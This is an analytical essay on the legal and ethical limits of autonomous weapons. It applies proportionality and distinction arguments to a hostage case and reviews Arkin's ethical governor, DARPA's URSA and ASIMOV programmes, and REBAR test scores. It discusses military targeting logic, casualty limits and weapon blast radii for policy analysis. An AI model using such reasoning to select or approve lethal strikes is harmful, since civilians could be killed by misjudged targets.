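In the hostage case, predicting the effect of the blast is trivial, since the missile kills everyone in the house. It is harder to know that four of the nine people are civilians, and a model of the blast cannot determine that. The claim that software can do this step well is therefore much better supported for predicting the explosion than for counting the people caught in it.

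The second step, estimating the anticipated military advantage, almost never produces a number. Zając points out that war has no equivalent of a chess program that can score each move. One tank may hardly matter, unless it blocks the road a general has chosen for an offensive. Soldiers at the scene often don't know such plans. A sergeant destroys a tank because it might kill him, or because the side that loses fewer tanks tends to win. Zając concludes that senior commanders are usually better placed to estimate the advantage and could pass their estimate to a machine as they now pass it to a pilot.

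The last step is judging whether the harm is excessive, which Zając thinks even people can't do precisely. Anyone who said that making seven families homeless to save one life was acceptable, but eight was not, would seem insane. The lawyer J. D. Wright proposed grading both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial and comparing the grades, but then people have to argue about what "moderate" means. They can still agree about extremes, such as that killing a hundred civilians to destroy one tank is almost always excessive and killing one usually isn't. Zając's proposals need only that much agreement, because a commander can set the limit well inside the range that most people would accept.

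### Keeping the machine away from civilians

Zając's simplest solution is to avoid having the machine weigh civilian harm. Nobody has to weigh it if no civilians are near the target, or if precautions remove the danger to them. According to Zając, this is true of most fighting at sea, almost all fighting in the air, and some land warfare in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. Elsewhere, a commander could order the machine to hold fire whenever it expected more than negligible civilian harm. Critics have said that such a restriction would make the weapons pointless, but Zając replies that military planners care most about control of the air and sea, where it would hinder them little.

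Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, reached a similar result in a reply to Human Rights Watch. They separate a weapon that is unlawful in itself from one that somebody uses unlawfully. A weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets is unlawful in itself only if nobody could ever use it without putting civilians at excessive risk. They compare such a weapon to the inaccurate Scud missiles of the 1991 Gulf War, which were unlawful to fire at cities even though the cities contained military targets. By the same reasoning, they argue, a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier at all could lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or operate from a warship far from shipping routes. It would need a limit on where it could go and arguably on how long it could operate, since few places stay empty of civilians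 for ever.

The article usually cited for the view that lawfulness depends on use is stricter about towns. It requires an autonomous weapon designed to attack people in urban areas to have sensors and software good enough to distinguish civilians from fighters. Otherwise the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and nobody may use it. The user must also switch on any sensor that would help. The article's position therefore does not avoid the perception problem in the house.

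A commander who follows a rule against using autonomous robots where civilians are present will not send one to a house known to hold hostages. That decision is correct, but the commander makes it, not the robot. The rule can fail if a patrol wrongly reports that a village is deserted except for fighters in one house, because a robot that cannot recognise civilians cannot catch the mistake. The rule is more reliable at sea, where a commander can watch the approaches for many miles, than at a building that civilians could enter unseen through a back door.

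### Approving one strike in advance

Zając's second solution allows some civilian harm. A commander studies one target, decides what destroying it is worth, and sets a limit on civilian deaths. The machine flies to the target, makes its own collateral damage estimate, and attacks only if the estimate is within the limit. Zając considers this morally no different from giving the same instructions to a pilot. He thinks the machine might follow them more closely, because a pilot who wants the mission to succeed may lower the estimate, perhaps without noticing.

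Armed forces already use limits of this kind, and journalists have reported much-criticised ones in Gaza. The US military uses the non-combatant casualty value, a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs a more senior commander's approval. This number determines who may approve a strike, but it does not make the strike lawful. An officer whose limit is three may still refuse to risk two civilians for a worthless target, and a general may lawfully approve a strike above the limit if the target is important enough. With Zając's machine, nobody would review the strike again once the estimate of civilian deaths fell below the limit.

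Suppose the commander knows about all four hostages. A limit of four permits the missile and a limit of three forbids it, so the commander makes the decision by choosing the number. This leaves the judgment with a person, as Zając wants. But the machine still has to choose among the permitted options. A limit of four also permits an armed entry that would probably kill one hostage, but a machine with orders to stop as many fighters as possible would fire the missile. The commander therefore has to add an instruction to use the least harmful means that would work.

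The limit also relies on the machine's count. In a made-up case, the machine recognises each hostage as a civilian 80 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and it never mistakes a fighter for a hostage. It fires the missile whenever it counts no more hostages than the limit allows.

| Limit on civilian deaths | Chance that it fires the missile at the four hostages |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59% |
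| 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0 | 0.16% |

With a limit of three, missing one of the four hostages is enough to cause the strike, whereas with a limit of zero the machine has to miss all four. A low limit can therefore make up for a good deal of poor detection, which supports Zając's cautious approach. The figures are too favourable, though, because errors in a house are unlikely to be independent, since smoke or a closed door could hide all four hostages at once.

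A limit of zero also has a drawback, because it rules out the armed entry, in which one hostage would probably die. If the captors start killing the hostages, the machine stays outside while all four die.

### A standing figure for each kind of target

Armies also attack targets that nobody has chosen beforehand, such as a tank that appears on a road. For these, Zając suggests that commanders decide every few days how many civilian deaths could be acceptable for destroying a tank, an artillery piece or an air-defence vehicle in a particular sector. The machine would search that sector and apply the figure, which critics call a "price tag", to each target it found.

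Zając answers some critics who think nobody can fix such a value in advance. Markus Wagner argued that nobody could know ahead of time what destroying a radar station would be worth at a given moment. Zając agrees if "ahead of time" means before the war, but not if it means a few hours. Artillery shells and torpedoes also take time to arrive, and nobody concludes that their users cannot judge proportionality. Louise Doswald-Beck objected that no one can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając replies that people can't give an exact number, but they can name one that is clearly too high and another that is clearly acceptable. If they couldn't, he argues, no commander could apply the proportionality rule.

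He also denies that a formula is inhuman. During the COVID pandemic, specialists worked out in advance who should get vaccines first, and few people would have preferred each local doctor to go by intuition. The comparison partly answers the complaint that formulas are callous. It is a weaker defence of the figures themselves, because a vaccine formula distributes a benefit, while a price tag permits someone to kill people who have no part in the fight.

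The best feature of the proposal is that the machine would usually err by accepting less civilian harm than a soldier would. It would count only a tank's general value in wearing down the enemy and ignore any special importance the tank had that day. It could sometimes err the other way. For example, an abandoned tank has little value, but a machine that cannot tell it is abandoned would still risk civilians to destroy it. Zając says commanders must allow for this when they decide whether to send the machine. The limit on civilian harm also applies to each strike separately. A commander who would accept one civilian death for one tank might not accept twenty for twenty, so the machine would need a limit on the total as well.

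Zając confines this solution to military hardware, so it doesn't cover the five fighters. Someone could extend it by allowing, for example, half a civilian death per fighter. An attack on the house could then kill at most 2.5 civilians, and the machine would not fire the missile. But this limit would be the same whether the fighters were asleep or shooting at wounded soldiers outside. Destroying a tank of a given type has a fairly stable minimum value to the attacker, while the value of attacking a man with a rifle may go from almost nothing to a great deal within minutes, and he can surrender.

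### When the commander's judgment goes out of date

Any judgment made before launch eventually goes out of date, and how soon depends on the target. Zając thinks a railway line that supplies the enemy will probably be just as important tomorrow, whereas a civilian building may stop being key to the enemy's defences within an hour. The house is clearly the second kind of target.

The captors might bring the hostages in after launch. If the commander approved the missile because the house held only fighters, and the machine doesn't count the people inside again, it kills four people whose deaths nobody had considered. A machine that keeps counting until it can no longer divert the missile could still apply the limit. But it would have to do the hardest part of the perception task alone and in a hurry, which the advance approval seemed to make unnecessary.

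A limit on civilian deaths doesn't change if one of the fighters surrenders. Zając would leave him out of the proportionality calculation as long as the comrades around him are still fighting, because otherwise his protected status would give them a military benefit. That helps with the missile but not with an armed entry, where the machine must not aim at him, a rule that no casualty limit can express.

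Surrender also reduces the military value of an attack. The commander might be willing to risk two hostages to stop five fighters, but if four of them surrender, the same limit still allows the machine to risk two hostages to stop one fighter. The commander could make the limit fall with each surrender, but this would work only if the machine could recognise surrenders reliably.

If the radio link fails, nobody can correct an outdated limit. Zając compares this to a pilot or submarine crew who lose contact and act on old orders, and says the machine's strike would be no more criminal than theirs. He is probably right about blame, but the machine's decision may still be worse, because a pilot who sees a white sheet at the window can break off the attack without permission. Zając cites the view that people at the pilot's level should seldom halt a strike on their own, since they don't know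 how important the target is, but that view makes an exception for extreme civilian harm.

A cautious designer could make the machine abort when the link fails. The US directive of 2012, which Schmitt and Thurnher cite, came close to this. It required a weapon to stop or ask for further instructions if it could not finish its engagement in the time the commander intended. Aborting seems the right default in the basic hostage case, since only an opportunity is lost. It is much worse for the soldiers pinned down outside. An enemy who knows about the default can also defeat the machine with a jammer, and Zając himself names bad communications as one of the two main reasons for using autonomous weapons. The other is the pace of the fighting, which also leaves no time to ask for instructions.

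### Wood's argument that critics misread distinction

The limits discussed so far concern how much incidental harm to accept, but they don't explain why a commander may launch a machine that will sometimes aim at the wrong person. Nathan Wood, who studies military ethics at the Hamburg University of Technology, addresses this problem in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. His main example is the command centre with five to ten civilians present, where a bomb would kill them all and a drone would mistakenly shoot three to five.

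He first argues that the law binds people rather than weapons. The principle of distinction regulates attacks, and only people carry out attacks. A rifle or a grenade cannot tell civilians from combatants, and the law has never required it to. The law also permits some civilian deaths that a commander foresees.

Wood then asks who breaks the law when the drone shoots a cleaner, and when. If the commander breaks it at launch, by using a weapon that cannot distinguish well enough, he would also break it by dropping a bomb, which distinguishes even less. The breach might instead happen when the drone fires, but Wood replies that the commander has the same intention with either weapon, which is to destroy the command centre despite deaths he foresees. Wood also argues that the drone cannot be at fault because it is not an agent. The treaty defines attacks as acts of violence, and in Wood's view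 a machine does not act. It executes a process that the commander started, much as a shell follows its path after the gun has fired.

So anyone who calls the drone unlawful must say the same of the bomb. But the bomb is stipulated to be proportionate, so the drone is lawful too. The duty to take precautions then favours the drone, unless the commander needs to keep it for another mission. Wood concludes that a weapon's defects restrict the missions on which a commander may use it, but do not make it unlawful everywhere. The weapon only has to be predictable enough for the mission.

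Wood is right that the law binds people rather than drones, but his inference from the bomb to the drone is less secure. If the commander sent a soldier he knew kept mistaking mops for rifles, the soldier's errors might be honest, but the commander would have to explain why he sent him. The decision to send is a plausible place to look for a breach, and for a drone that decision is the launch, where Wood says there is none. The comparison doesn't settle the matter against Wood, because the commander might have a good explanation, such as that the only alternative was to bomb the building.

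The case for the machine depends heavily on the alternatives. In the hostage case, the missile kills four hostages. If the machine has a probability *e* of shooting each hostage, it kills 4*e* on average, which is fewer than four whenever *e* is below 1. Wood would also require the deaths to be proportionate and the means to be the least harmful one feasible, and his argument rests mainly on the second condition. His example omits the option of a person flying the same drone remotely and choosing each target. If the link holds and the pilot makes fewer mistakes than the software, the duty to use the least harmful means favours the pilot over the software, just as it favours the drone over the missile. Wood's conclusion is strongest when the link is down and there is no time to wait, and neither is true of the basic hostage case.

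In a footnote on hostages, Wood reports that some scholars, and in his reading the International Criminal Court, would say that bombing a target itself breaches the principle of distinction when destroying it inevitably kills the civilians inside. He rejects this view because it would reward hostage-taking by making any target immune once the enemy had put captives in it. His worry seems overstated in the case of the house. The stricter view would rule out the missile but still allow an armed entry that the hostages might survive. Holding hostages would protect the captors from attack altogether only if soldiers or robots had no way in.

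Wood also accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy fighter would violate the ban on leaving no survivors. He therefore thinks autonomous weapons need at least a minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless commanders use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as a single strike that cannot be followed by a second one on the wounded. A robot going from room to room would need to recognise such people.

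### The Red Cross's case for prohibition

The ICRC shares Wood's premise that people must make the legal judgment before they activate the weapon, but it draws nearly the opposite conclusion. A user who has to settle everything in advance must be able to foresee what the weapon will do, and the ICRC thinks nobody can do that for some weapons. As of December 2026 it wants a treaty that prohibits two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts the others. One of its representatives stressed to Al-Monitor (2026) in August that it is not asking for a ban on all of them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supports the same two prohibitions, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

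One prohibition would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to "blind firing". It is especially concerned about systems that keep learning after activation and swarms whose members interact in ways nobody planned. A commander cannot direct an unpredictable weapon at a specific target or limit its effects, so the ICRC considers it likely to be indiscriminate under existing law. Wood's standard of "predictable enough for the mission" would probably exclude many of the same weapons from a house with hostages in it, though the two positions differ more about a mission in an empty desert.

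The other prohibition would cover weapons aimed at people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes to ban any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The main reason is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently from pain, or crawl towards the enemy to get help, and no general profile could list all the ways people show they are out of the fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It worries most about swarms, which could keep striking people who were already wounded until nobody was left.

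The ICRC's other reasons for banning autonomous weapons aimed at people would apply however well the machine decided. Police forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also obtain them. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that such weapons reduce human life to data. It cites the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines as a precedent, and argues that a ban would work best if governments agreed on it before anyone developed the weapons.

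For the weapons that remained legal, the ICRC wants limits on the area, duration and scale of their use, human supervision, and no use where civilians are present. It would also allow them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects can stop being military before the weapon strikes, as when a civilian bus carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers, which is the ICRC's example. The house, too, is military only while the fighters use it. Under the ICRC's rules, a commander could not send an autonomous weapon against the house or the people in it, but he could still send soldiers, or a robot with a person choosing each target.

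The ICRC's rule would prevent every error in the hostage case that comes from the machine's own choice of target, but also any rescue that only an autonomous machine could carry out. If the captors have jammed the radio and begun to kill the hostages, and no soldiers are near, more hostages would die under the rule whenever a machine would have shot fewer of them than the captors. Nobody knows how often such a case would arise or how well a machine would do in it. The rule is easier to justify while that remains unknown, because cases in which a person can choose the target are surely much more common.

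Governments have not adopted either prohibition. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The meeting ended on 21 November with a pledge to hold further talks and develop new rules within two years, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement did not settle whether the new rules would be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not give a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 3 December, the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog published a post that again called for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people.

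The content of the rules is also undecided. The draft that government experts considered in the summer would have required human judgment and control and prohibited weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit. As the ICRC complained in August, the draft did not ban targeting people, and the drafters had removed an earlier clause that allowed the weapons to target only objects that are military by nature.

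## Prototypes of rule-following weapons and their tests in simulation

Before a machine can follow the limits that governments or commanders agree on, someone must turn them into software. The best-known attempt is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin built with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In his final report to the US Army, which paid for the work, Arkin described the goal as an artificial "conscience" for robots (*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, 2009).

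The governor is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The rest of the robot's software proposes actions, and the governor checks any lethal ones before the command reaches the weapons. It does not choose targets, but it can approve the action, change the weapon or the firing position, or block the action.

### From the certainty score to the order to fire

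The governor evaluates a strike only when the robot has authority to use lethal force, the attack is militarily necessary, and someone has accepted responsibility for it.

The perception software first gives each target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty score, λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ, for each class. The robot may not attack if λ is below τ, for example if λ is 0.85 and τ is 0.9. It could then try to raise λ, for instance by moving to get a better view.

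The governor next checks the prohibitions. Each is a record containing a description in ordinary English, the source of the rule, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical formula. The formula for the ban on attacking cultural property is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which is true if the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a landmark. The governor turns sensor and map data into a list of true statements and checks each formula against it. If any formula is true, the governor blocks the strike, however valuable the target.

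Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a permanent store, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement go into a temporary store because they differ from mission to mission.

If no prohibition applies, the governor checks for an obligation, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Unless at least one applies, the robot does not fire, even at a lawful target. After any refusal, the governor reports which rule stopped the strike, so that the robot's planning software or a human commander can try something else.

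Requiring a positive order is a safeguard, but it turns the law's permission to kill fighters into a command. Once a commander has entered an obligation, only a prohibition or the proportionality check can stop the strike. The governor cannot cancel it just because the killing seems pointless, for example when the fighters are about to leave.

If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor's algorithm also reclassifies him as a noncombatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. That is the right response, provided the perception software has recognised the surrender.

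### How the governor counts carnage

A strike that passes these checks goes to a proportionality routine, which starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position from which that weapon would still work, rejects any that would break a prohibition, and calculates the "carnage" for the rest. If the lowest figure is acceptable, the routine approves that weapon and position. Otherwise it repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and the robot holds fire if no weapons are left.

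Carnage combines the expected damage to buildings with the expected casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. The routine estimates these by drawing circles around the point of impact. For the GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, the prototype assumes that fighters become casualties within 1,000 feet, civilians become casualties within 2,000 feet, and buildings are damaged within 500 feet. For a Hellfire missile, the distances are 10, 20 and 10 feet, in the same order. The designers invented these numbers for the demonstration. They do not say how the routine weighs damage to buildings against civilian casualties, although it must do so to produce a single total.

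Whether the carnage is too high depends on the target's military necessity, which runs from 1 to 5.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The designers also invented this table, and the governor receives the necessity level with the rest of the mission. The software therefore applies a judgment people have already made about what harm is "excessive", much as in Zając's scheme of preset figures for tanks and artillery. The table contains no prohibitions at level 5, so a commander who gives a target top priority in effect switches off the proportionality test.

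The order of the search is also a problem, because the routine stops at the first weapon that would do a tolerable amount of harm and may never evaluate a weaker one that would kill fewer civilians. To satisfy the duty to take precautions, it would have to compare all the weapons that could achieve the objective.

### Two missions in a simulator

The team tested the governor in MissionLab, its laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfires and two GBU-12s flew a fixed route over two "kill zones", the only places where it could attack. The team set the drone's ordinary software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent a strike. The scenario had no high-priority targets and a military necessity of 2.

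In one mission, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside a kill zone and the drone had identified them with confidence, but the governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the drone flew on without attacking. No civilians were present, and the result did not depend on the drone telling mourners from fighters.

The other mission is closer to the hostage case. The drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy, and the obligation to engage convoys applied, so the governor searched for a release position. It rejected those where the bomb would damage the hospital, which the law protects, or the apartment building, where the damage would exceed what the table allowed. It eventually found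 and approved a position for a GBU-12 that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi.

The drone's Hellfires had a much smaller blast and might have spared the taxi. The prototype gave each one a 20 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy. If the shots were independent, firing all four would have succeeded about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), against 90 per cent for the bomb. Someone should have to decide whether the higher chance of success is worth the lives of the people in the taxi. The routine omits that decision because it checks the bomb first and the bomb passes.

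Both missions ended as the designers intended, which shows that the code follows its rules. The simulator supplied nearly everything else, including the enemy's identity, the positions of the buildings and the taxi, the weapons' effects and the value of the target. Arkin lists videos of several demonstrations, including one of a "guilt" mechanism that changes the robot's behaviour. Neither the missions nor the demonstrations provide an error rate, because the designers chose the scenes, knew the right answers and did not test how often the governor would fail in scenes they had not planned for.

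### The hostage case, run by hand

The same project included a survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public about military robots. The typical respondent was a young American or Western European man who liked robots, yet the results suggested that armies should avoid using robots for hostage rescue. The survey measured opinions and did not test how the governor would perform.

Running the algorithm on the house requires some assumptions. Suppose τ is 0.9, the necessity is 2, and the commander has entered the obligation "hostiles in the building must be engaged". One civilian death counts as low collateral damage, two or three as medium, and four as high. The robot can use the missile or a less effective weapon, the gun it would carry on an armed entry. Using the gun would kill one hostage. The missile is aimed at the fighters' position, so the ban on attacking civilians does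 not block it, and the hostages count as collateral damage.

| Step | Hostages detected | Hostages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Five fighters above 0.9, four civilians | Five fighters above 0.9, nobody else |
| Prohibitions | None applies | None applies |
| Obligation | Applies | Applies |
| Missile | Four civilian deaths: too high | No civilian deaths: acceptable |
| Armed entry | One civilian death: acceptable | Not tried |
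| Outcome | Armed entry | Missile kills all nine |

If the perception software detects the hostages, the governor correctly rejects the missile and chooses the entry. But if the software misses them, the governor would correctly apply its rules to a list of the people in the house that omits the hostages, and would approve the missile even at a necessity of 1. The robot's records would then show a strike that satisfied all the rules.

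The result is the same if the software detects the four hostages but classes them as fighters with a certainty of 0.95. The threshold helps only when the software is unsure. If its certainty that a hostage is a fighter is 0.6, the robot is not allowed to target him, but the carnage routine still needs a rule for counting someone it can't confidently classify who is standing next to a target. Counting him as a civilian would match the legal presumption and would block the missile if all four hostages scored that low.

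The designers acknowledge a major assumption of their research, that a robot can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty despite the fog of war. They believe engineers will eventually build robots that can do this.

Even with perfect perception, the governor could make bad decisions. If wounded soldiers were pinned down outside, a commander might raise the necessity to 5. The governor would then approve the missile immediately, without checking that an entry would stop four of the five fighters and kill only one hostage. In the rescue variant, the governor is too restrictive, because carnage, like a penalty that covers only the machine's own killings, does not count the captors' victims. At a necessity of 1, the governor would block an entry that would save three of the four hostages.

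### Objections to the design and Arkin's answers

Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* that the governor does nothing to solve the problem of recognising people and objects, and the second run confirms this. Like Purves and colleagues, he rejects the idea that ethics is a set of clear rules with a clear ranking for when they clash. To tell murder from lawful killing, a machine would have to apply concepts such as intention, rights and justice, and he doubts that any computer will manage this in the foreseeable future.

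That forecast looks weaker now that language models can explain why a hostage remains a civilian. The governor also doesn't need to understand why murder is evil to block a missile launch. Sparrow's criticism applies better to the table of acceptable damage. The table's five levels of necessity and four of damage are a very crude substitute for a judgment that depends on who is in danger outside the house, what else the attacker could do and how long it can wait.

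In a paper published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin acknowledges problems that Schieman also describes, such as conflicts between abstract rules. He thinks war is a more promising area than most because people already agree on just war theory as the basis for conduct there. But that agreement doesn't settle close cases, such as those on which Solis and Haque disagree.

Arkin has also suggested letting an operator watch the robot's ethical reasoning and step in before it does something wrong. Other writers would have the robot call a human whenever its programming cannot resolve a situation. Sparrow replies that a robot that calls for help loses the speed and independence that made it attractive as a weapon. He adds that a machine that cannot judge an attack reliably cannot be trusted to notice when its judgment is unreliable.

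The second reply seems too strong. A robot with a certainty threshold can flag a doubtful target without resolving the doubt, and calling the commander would save the hostages whenever their scores fell below the threshold. But the robot would not call if it misidentified them with high certainty.

Two of Arkin's other answers persuade Sparrow more. One is to confine the weapons to settings such as submarine warfare, where civilians are rare. The other is that robots need only do better than human soldiers, as Arkin expects them to eventually. Sparrow still thinks that comparison with soldiers may be the wrong standard. An army could not excuse deliberately or negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that others usually kill three. An army can reasonably demand perfect compliance from soldiers, he argues, because they are free to comply. As with Wood's drone,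 the strength of this objection depends on what else the commander could send.

Researchers have built several other rule-following robots, but those that UNODA describes mostly make lower-stakes decisions. The US Naval Postgraduate School tested constraints on underwater vehicles, which had to complete a search without entering forbidden areas. A group in Bristol added an "ethical layer" to two small humanoid robots to demonstrate a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Arkin's own laboratory adapted the governor for a robot that intervenes when relations between Parkinson's patients and their carers deteriorate. These projects suggest that checking actions against rules can work as a software design, but they give little evidence about how a robot would decide whether to kill fighters who are among hostages. Arkin wrote in 2017 that battlefield use was probably "a decade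 or two away".

### DARPA's attempt to detect hostile intent

The governor needed someone else to tell fighters from civilians. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, worked on part of that problem in its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA) programme. The agency's summary, *URSA*, gives the aim as quickly identifying hostile intent in cities, where buildings hide threats and civilians need protection. Otherwise, soldiers on foot have to do this.

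Besides looking for weapons, the system would use drones and other sensors to measure how people responded to events around them, according to GCN (2018), a trade publication. Some events would occur naturally and the system would create others. Software would then use people's reactions to help infer their intentions.

In a street, a drone's order to drop weapons might separate a fighter from a passer-by. It would probably work less well in the house, because the order tests how people act under threat, and both the drone and the captors threaten the hostages. The hostage with the rifle might keep hold of it because his captors would shoot him if he obeyed. A captor who wanted to pass for a hostage could put his down at once.

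DARPA brought in ethics advisers at the start, which the programme's manager, Philip Root, described as a new approach in Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019). *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) lists four companies in the first phase. Kitware, a software company that worked on the project, counts three teams and reports that DARPA selected only Kitware's team, led by SoarTech, for the second phase. The selection suggests that this team did better than its rivals, but DARPA does not appear to have published how often any of the systems mistook a bystander for a threat. Without that figure, URSA is not evidence for or against the governor's main assumption.

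### Readiness levels and the ASIMOV programme

DARPA's current work on the subject aims to score how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to carry it out. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) is its call for proposals to develop these scores. The programme does not build weapons or the software that controls them. The scores would be modelled on the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is. They would cover the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

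The call planned two twelve-month phases and set targets for the benchmark itself. In the first phase, the benchmark had to be able to assess 80 per cent of test scenarios and, as a test of consistency, return the correct level in 68 per cent of trials that differed only slightly. Both targets rose to 95 per cent in the second phase.

ASIMOV puts less emphasis on the step that failed in the hostage case. DARPA says it aims to measure how weapons reason about ethically complex attacks, rather than how well they detect objects. The call does list the accuracy of target identification as something researchers could measure. It also proposes harder scenarios for the second phase, with civilians close to the target and enemies who use deception.

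In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organisations, including Kitware, Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

Work from the University of New South Wales gives one reason for doubt. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, assume that acceptable measures of things like civilian harm already exist. They propose weighting these measures automatically, because no human could review every choice in a very large set of simulations. Measures that vary in informative ways would get more weight. In their example, casualties that stay high in every scenario would count for less in the decision because they vary little.

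This makes sense for choosing between attacks that would all kill about the same number of people, but it is a bad way to decide whether to attack at all. If every simulated attack on the house killed four hostages, the deaths would barely affect the ranking, although they would be the best reason to reject every attack. Including "hold fire" among the options would help, because casualties would then vary between options. Akay and colleagues also leave the final choice among a few options to a human commander.

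### Scoring the convoy

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a version of the readiness levels. DARPA funded the work, and two of the authors are at Lockheed Martin. For each of the five principles, a weapon would receive a number for legal compliance. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters record ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as B for honour.

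The letter A stands for "double intention", which means deliberately reducing civilian casualties as far as possible and accepting the disadvantages of doing so. It is odd to treat all of this as optional, since the duty to take precautions already covers much of it. It should be hard for a weapon that made no such effort to earn a 1.

The scores draw on a diagram that divides the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller claims, each narrow enough to check against evidence. Three assessments then determine the final level. The ethical difficulty of the mission and the ethical capability of the weapon are fixed before any simulation begins. Assessors judge the weapon's capability from its specifications, design and testing records. The third assessment, ethical activity, is what the weapon does in the simulator, and can change from one run to the next.

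Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with the convoy scene from the 2009 demonstration. The nearby hospital and apartment building would make the mission difficult. Records of the drone's sensors and of its software for estimating blast damage would count towards its capability. The simulator would then generate many variants of the scene, perhaps with the taxi closer to the convoy or more people in the apartments, and assessors would score the drone's behaviour in each.

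This is a clear improvement on showing one successful run, because a drone that avoided the hospital once might hit it when the convoy moved fifty yards. The capability score is harder to defend as evidence of good decisions. Good design records are a reason to expect good behaviour, but they should not offset bad behaviour in the simulator. The paper does not give the formula for combining the three assessments, so readers cannot tell whether they could. It also reports no scores for any weapon. DARPA's *ASIMOV*, the programme's official page, still listed only aims in January 2026.

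### The first published scores

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded project whose team includes researchers from Kitware, has since published some results from testing a simulated quadcopter that searched an area for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reported what it found. The team broke the five principles down into 135 things the simulator could measure, then created 215 versions of the mission that varied the drone's direction of approach, how well the targets were concealed, and how many civilians were present and how close they were.

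The drone classified both civilians and enemies well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders when it should have held back, even in versions with low difficulty scores. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians are likely to be present.

The drone could usually recognise the bystanders but did not use that information when it decided what to mark, which is the reverse of the failure in the hostage case. The reason is probably that none of its conditions for acting on a target concerned bystanders. Those conditions included high confidence, several viewing angles and consistent labels from one video frame to the next. A prohibition like those the ethical governor uses might prevent much of this error.

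A drone's score can rise when it fails a test, so a buyer who looked only at the score could wrongly think that the drone had improved. Each test has a difficulty from 0 to 100. The drone's score for a run is the lowest difficulty among the tests it passed, and a separate "confidence" figure is the share of tests it passed. In an example from the paper, a drone passes tests with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, so it scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. In the next run it fails the easiest test, so its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67 per cent.

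The difficulty rating of a single test also depends on its easiest feature, so a flight through thick fog counts as easy if there is no rain. This rule keeps a drone from being credited for difficulty that may not have been there, but it complicates the finding about bystanders. Some missions rated easy may have been hard in other ways, so the drone's failures in the easy missions do not prove that it fails in simple scenes.

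Diller and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator cannot measure everything that matters, including how well the hardware would resist an enemy's tampering. Their drone also searched for equipment from the air and never had to identify people inside a building, so it could perform well on all 215 versions and still miss four hostages behind a wall.

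## Controlled tests of machine perception and of language models' targeting choices

Software can learn from labelled pictures to find people, because human bodies have a typical shape, temperature and way of moving. But whether someone is a civilian or a hostage depends on their situation, which may not be visible. The four hostages could be the same age as their captors, wear similar clothes and sit in the same room, so even a sharp image of all nine people might contain nothing that distinguishes the two groups.

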